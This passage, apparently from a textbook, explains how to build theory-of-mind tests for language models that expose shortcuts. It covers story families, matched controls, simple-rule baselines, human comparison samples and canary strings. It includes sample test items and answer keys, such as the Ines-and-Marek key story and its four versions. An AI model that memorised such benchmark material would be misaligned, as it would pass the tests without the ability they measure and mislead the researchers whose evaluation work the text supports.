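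The missing control would resemble the photographs that Sahin and colleagues used for questions about beliefs. In the picture frame task, a delivery robot following a printed work order for cabinet 40 could replace Agent 1, and Agent 0 would have to correct the order before the robot acted on it. If a model corrected the order in time but left Agent 1 to guess, it would have a specific problem with partners' knowledge. If it was late in both cases, it would more likely have a general problem passing on urgent information.

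## Building a test that exposes shortcuts

Researchers have usually added controls only after somebody found a fault in a published test. The same faults recur, so a tester can guard against most of them from the start. The table lists the steps of a procedure for doing this, each with an earlier failure it would have prevented or revealed.

| Step | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and what would refute it | Dyer gave no score for BORIS that a new story could have lowered |
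| 2. List what a reader should understand from each story | Dyer's list of questions did not include whether Susan was kidnapped |
| 3. Write stories in families and score whole families | Always answering "no" would have scored 100 per cent on SimpleToM's first question |
| 4. Add matched questions that involve no mind | Components of Qwen that seemed specific to false beliefs also handled photographs and Python lists |
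| 5. Reword the stories and questions | GPT-4 seemed to miss a tactless remark until researchers asked about it differently |
| 6. Give the test to people | Only 20 per cent of people agreed with ToMi's answer when an apple went into the pantry |
| 7. Include subjects that nobody prepared for | SAM had one script, so it never had to work out what kind of situation a story described |
| 8. Run simple rules on the test | One rule got 95 per cent on Hi-ToM |
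| 9. Have outsiders write the stories | The Yale students wrote SAM's stories to suit the program |
| 10. Record every change and publish every output | Dyer added rules before BORIS read DIVORCE-2, but did not list them |

### Saying what would count as failure

A claim should be narrow enough for a result to contradict it. "The model has theory of mind" is too broad, because its defenders can blame any wrong answer on an odd question. A better claim is that, in short English stories, the model correctly predicts where a person will look for something, whether or not that person knows it has moved.

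Before running the test, the tester writes down which results would refute the claim. For example, the model might score more than 20 percentage points below people, a simple rule might do about as well as the model, or the model's score might drop sharply when the stories are no longer about objects. The 20-point margin is arbitrary, but writing it down beforehand keeps the tester from adjusting it to suit the result.

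Few test-builders are this careful. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review papers that introduced 445 tests for language models. About 78 per cent of the papers defined the ability they were testing, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent gave evidence that the test measured the ability, 32 per cent compared models with people, and 16 per cent used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty. These figures are rough, because experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately, but 16 per cent would be low even with a large error.

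Defining the ability also means deciding what a reader should get from each story. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that test-builders usually skip this step and look for questions that seem hard, which they compare to training as a sprinter by copying whichever gym exercises look difficult. People who are free to write any question also tend to leave out those whose answers seem obvious to them, even when a program could easily answer wrongly.

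Dunietz and colleagues propose asking the same kinds of question about every story:

- **Space:** Where is everyone and everything?
- **Time:** What happens, and in what order?
- **Cause:** How does one event lead to another?
- **Motive:** How do people's beliefs, desires and emotions lead to their actions?

They cite Schank and Abelson in support of the last two. They also interpret every "why" question as a comparison. In their example, a dog called Rover runs out into the rain and straight back into the house. A good answer explains why he ran in *rather than staying outside*: he was outside, things outside get wet when it rains, and he would prefer not to get wet.

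To test for false beliefs, the tester should also ask what each person believes at each point in the story, including people who never act on those beliefs. The question about motive covers a belief only if it leads to an action. In BORIS's kidnapping story, Karen falsely believed that Mary was out, but this didn't affect anything Karen did, so the question about motive would not reveal it.

### Forty families of stories

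Suppose the tester commissions 40 families of stories, each about an object that somebody moves. The four versions in a family combine two changes. The owner is either present or away when the object moves, and somebody either does or doesn't tell her about it afterwards. This is one version from one family:

Ines and Marek are sitting at a table with a blue tin and a green tin on it. Ines puts the spare key in the blue tin and closes the lid. Ines goes to the shops. Marek moves the key to the green tin and closes the lid. Later, Marek phones Ines at the shops to say they need milk. Ines comes home and wants the key. Which tin does she open first?

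Swapping the third and fourth sentences puts Ines at the table during the move. Changing the end of the phone call to "that the key is now in the green tin" tells her about it. These are the right answers:

| | Marek says that they need milk | Marek says that the key is in the green tin |
|---|---|---|
| Ines leaves, then Marek moves the key | Blue | Green |
| Marek moves the key, then Ines leaves | Green | Green |

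In every version, Ines goes out and Marek phones her, so neither event reveals the answer. The two versions about milk contain the same sentences in a different order, so a rule that only checks which words appear can't get both right.

The next table shows how different ways of answering would score on all 40 families. The last two rows assume that a reader's slips are independent of one another.

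| How the answers arise | Items right | Families completed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the new place | 75% | 0 |
| The old place whenever the owner was away | 75% | 0 |
| The old place unless somebody told her | 75% | 0 |
| Guessing between the two places | 50% | 2.5 on average |
| Tracking her belief, with a slip on one item in four | 75% | About 13 |
| Tracking her belief, with a slip on one item in twenty | 95% | About 33 |

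The three rules and the careless reader all get 75 per cent of the items right, so the item score can't distinguish them. Scoring whole families separates the rules from the careless reader, because a rule fails the same version in every family, while the careless reader gets some families entirely right. The pattern of errors also helps identify the rule. For example, a model that fails only when Ines missed the move but Marek told her about it is probably answering "the old place" whenever she was away.

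A model that guesses every answer would complete, on average, one family in 16, since each of the four answers has an even chance of being right. It would complete seven or more of the 40 families only about 1 per cent of the time. Forty families are therefore enough to rule out guessing, but too few to rank good models. If a model completes 30, its true rate could be from about 60 to 86 per cent, so it may be no worse than a model that completes 34.

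Dunietz and colleagues scored their own test in a similar way. They wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories, asked for each piece of information in at least two ways, and gave credit only if every answer in a group was right. XLNet, a language model from 2019, got 37 per cent of the individual questions right but only 20 per cent of the groups. Two colleagues of the researchers averaged 96 per cent on questions and 93 per cent on groups. The study was very small, with only two stories and two people, but XLNet's score fell by 17 points under group scoring while the people's average fell by 3.

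The closest precedent for the 40 families is the set of 40 tasks by Kosinski. His moved-object tasks had versions in which the owner saw the move or heard about it by phone. He added these controls after his first results, and they made a great difference to one version of GPT-3:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original false-belief stories | 90% | 95% |
| Revised stories and controls, all right | 20% | 75% |

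Revising the stories alone lowered GPT-3's score to 60 per cent, and the controls caused the rest of the drop. The two models had scored almost equally well on the original stories.

If all 40 families were written like the one about Ines, one simple rule would still complete them: answer "the old place" if the owner leaves before the move and the phone call isn't about the object. To defeat this rule, the families have to differ in how people miss events and how they find out about them. One owner might fall asleep at the table. Another might go out but watch the move through a camera, and a third might get a note about a different key. A rule that handled all of these cases would be very hard to distinguish from keeping track of what people know, so calling it a shortcut would no longer make much sense.

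### A printed list in place of Ines

A model may give a wrong answer about Ines because it lost track of the key. The control questions in the Sally-Anne test, which *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) calls the reality and memory questions, would catch some of these cases. But they are easier than the question about Sally's belief, because neither requires the model to work out which events somebody missed.

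A closer match would replace Ines's belief with a printed list of what is in each tin. Marek prints the list either before or after he moves the key, and later he either corrects it or doesn't. The question is which tin the list gives for the key. The answer is the blue tin only if he printed the list before the move and never corrected it, so the right answers have the same pattern as in the Ines stories. The same kinds of simple rule would get 75 per cent of the items right but would not get every item right in any family.

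If a model completed 35 families about lists but only 15 about people, it could evidently handle out-of-date information but would have a specific difficulty with people. If it completed 15 of each, it would more likely have trouble following the order of events. If it completed 35 of each, it would have succeeded at predicting what people will do, but this would give no reason to think it has a separate mechanism for reasoning about minds.

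### Rewording and human answers

The answer shouldn't change if the tester renames Ines, swaps the colours of the tins or mentions the green tin first. Changing "Where does she look?" to "Where does she think it is?" can affect the answers, though it seems just as harmless.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used 12 stories about moved objects, each in 16 versions. The versions varied whether the owner saw the move, which place the story mentioned first and which it mentioned last. The final sentence, which the reader had to complete, began either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". Answers from both people and the 41 fairly small models tested leaned more towards John having a false belief after "thinks" than after "looks for". Testers should therefore check whether people's answers also shift with the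 wording before counting such a shift as a fault in a model.

The same study shows why even simple stories need a human sample. Only about 83 per cent of the 613 participants, who each completed one passage, got it right. The best model reached 74.5 per cent. If each human answer had an independent 83 per cent chance of being right, people would get all four passages right in only 47 per cent of families, or about 19 out of 40. A tester who assumed people would complete all 40 would judge a model much too harshly.

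That figure of 19 is an estimate, because each participant reads one passage and so none answers all four versions in a family. Measuring it directly would require each person to answer all four, and they would soon notice what changes between them. Mixing in stories from other families makes the changes less obvious but doesn't hide them completely.

### New subjects, simple rules and outside writers

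If anyone has tuned the model or the prompt on stories about objects, the final test should also include stories about other subjects. In one such story, somebody could move a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday while a colleague is on a plane. The four versions work the same way, but a rule about containers doesn't help the model.

Some of the material should also come from ordinary writing. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, a 2026 thesis, examines tests of whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. Large language models had effectively solved many sets of specially written pronoun puzzles, but on some kinds of pronoun in real text they did worse than systems trained specifically for the task. Two tests of the same ability should roughly agree, and if they don't, at least one is probably measuring something else as well.

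The tester should then run simple rules on the finished stories, because writers introduce patterns without noticing. Zhong and colleagues' audit used a margin of 20 points over the most common answer, which would be too wide here. "The new place" is already right for 75 per cent of the items in these families, so a rule would have to reach 95 per cent to be flagged. Counting the families a rule completes avoids this problem, since always giving the most common answer completes none.

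A weak model can serve as another baseline. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a test in which each item mentioned two colours. A small model that could not track beliefs about beliefs scored 28 per cent, worse than guessing. When each item mentioned only one colour, so that copying it was enough, the same model scored 94 per cent. The model could evidently handle the question format but failed when copying no longer worked, which is good evidence that copying is not enough to pass the two-colour version.

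Like Kosinski's assistants, the people who write the stories should not know which result the tester hopes for. They also should not know which earlier stories the model got wrong, since choosing stories because a model fails them is as misleading as choosing them because it passes. A language model is also a poor choice of independent writer, particularly if it is the model being tested.

### What to record

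For each run, the tester should record the exact version of the model, the full prompt, any tools or surrounding program, how much reasoning the model could do and how many attempts it had. These settings can matter as much as the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with Hanabi, a cooperative card game that depends on working out what a partner believes. An agent built on GPT-4-turbo reached about half of the maximum score when the program around it made it reason explicitly about its partner and check its own moves. Without this help its score collapsed almost completely, so the higher score should be credited to the whole system and not to GPT-4-turbo alone.

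The same textbook also reports that o3 and o4-mini could become less accurate on theory-of-mind tests when researchers gave them more room to reason. A tester who tries five settings and publishes only the best result has fitted the system to the test, much as the Yale students fitted SAM to its stories.

Publishing every output lets other people mark the answers again. In one of Kosinski's tasks, a model had to say what a detective believed was in a container. The expected answers were bullets or pills, but a model might say "valuable evidence". Kosinski marked such answers wrong, but acknowledged that some were not clearly wrong. He also published the original tasks, the revised tasks and a log of the changes, so readers can see how far GPT-3's score fell and why.

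### What such a test costs

Forty families make 160 stories. Adding a matching set about lists doubles that, and rewording everything once doubles it again, to 640. People have to read all of them, and someone has to check that each small change altered only what it was meant to.

Even then, some answers will be open to dispute. A reader might decide that Ines was looking out of the window when Marek moved the key. In a pilot study, Dunietz and colleagues found that five annotators agreed more about where things were if they first sketched the scene. A sketch might well have revealed the problem with ToMi's pantry, because whoever drew it would have had to decide whether the pantry was in the kitchen.

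Dunietz and colleagues suggest grading answers written in the reader's own words with a method from research on summaries. Several people answer the question, and each fact counts for more when more of them mention it. An answer that leaves out a minor fact then loses only a little credit.

The tester can also drop stories that people disagree about, but this will raise the human score. The score used for comparison with the models should therefore come from a different group of people than the one that helped choose the stories.

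Careful control tends to make stories unnatural. People seldom move a key from one tin to another for no reason, so a reader may look for one. An editor could explain that Marek wants the blue tin for biscuits, but would have to add this to all four versions. Using a language model for this is risky because Getachew and Saparov found that model-written stories often didn't meet the specification for length, characters or events.

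Tests also become less useful once their stories are public, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private and adding a *canary string*, a distinctive code that developers can use to find the test and exclude it from their training data, though this works only if they search for it.

Keeping stories secret conflicts with publishing every output. One compromise is to write 80 families, publish half with all the models' answers, and keep the other half for a later test. But if a model runs only on a company's computers, the tester has to send the company the secret stories, which risks the "training away" that Hu and colleagues describe. The second half is therefore safe for about one round of testing, after which the tester should publish it too and commission new stories.

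### Matching claims to evidence

A model can give the same answers as people without using the same kind of computation. Hu and colleagues add that people who say a model has theory of mind may be making a still stronger claim, that this computation uses a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and works backwards from an action to the state of mind behind it. They use the mirror test to illustrate how the same behaviour can come from different computations. An animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and touching its own forehead counts as evidence that it recognises itself. An engineer could build a robot that passes without recognising itself, by programming it to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot.

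The 40 families mainly test whether a model gives the same answers as people. They can also provide evidence against particular computations, such as a rule about the first place mentioned, but they can't show that a model works the way a person does. Tests in which the model has to act on what a partner knows also compare its behaviour with people's. The table gives the strongest claim each kind of evidence can support by itself.

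| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A description of the program's design | The program can, or can't, represent a false belief |
| A session on stories the builders chose | The program can give these answers to these questions |
| A good score on unseen text | The method works on other texts of this kind, possibly through a shortcut |
| A score equal to people's | The model does as well as people on these questions |
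| Failure on an altered story that people get right | Success on the original story did not carry over to this change |
| Whole families completed, with varied wording, new subjects and shortcut baselines | The model's predictions depend on what people in the stories have seen and heard, across the situations tested |
| Much better scores on matched questions about lists or photographs | The model has a difficulty that is specific to people's beliefs |
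| A probe that reads a belief from a model's activity | The activity contains information about the belief |
| An intervention that changes the answer as predicted | The model uses that activity to answer these questions |
| Success at a task that depends on what a partner knows, with controls for habit and planning | The model can adapt its actions to a partner's knowledge in tasks of this kind |
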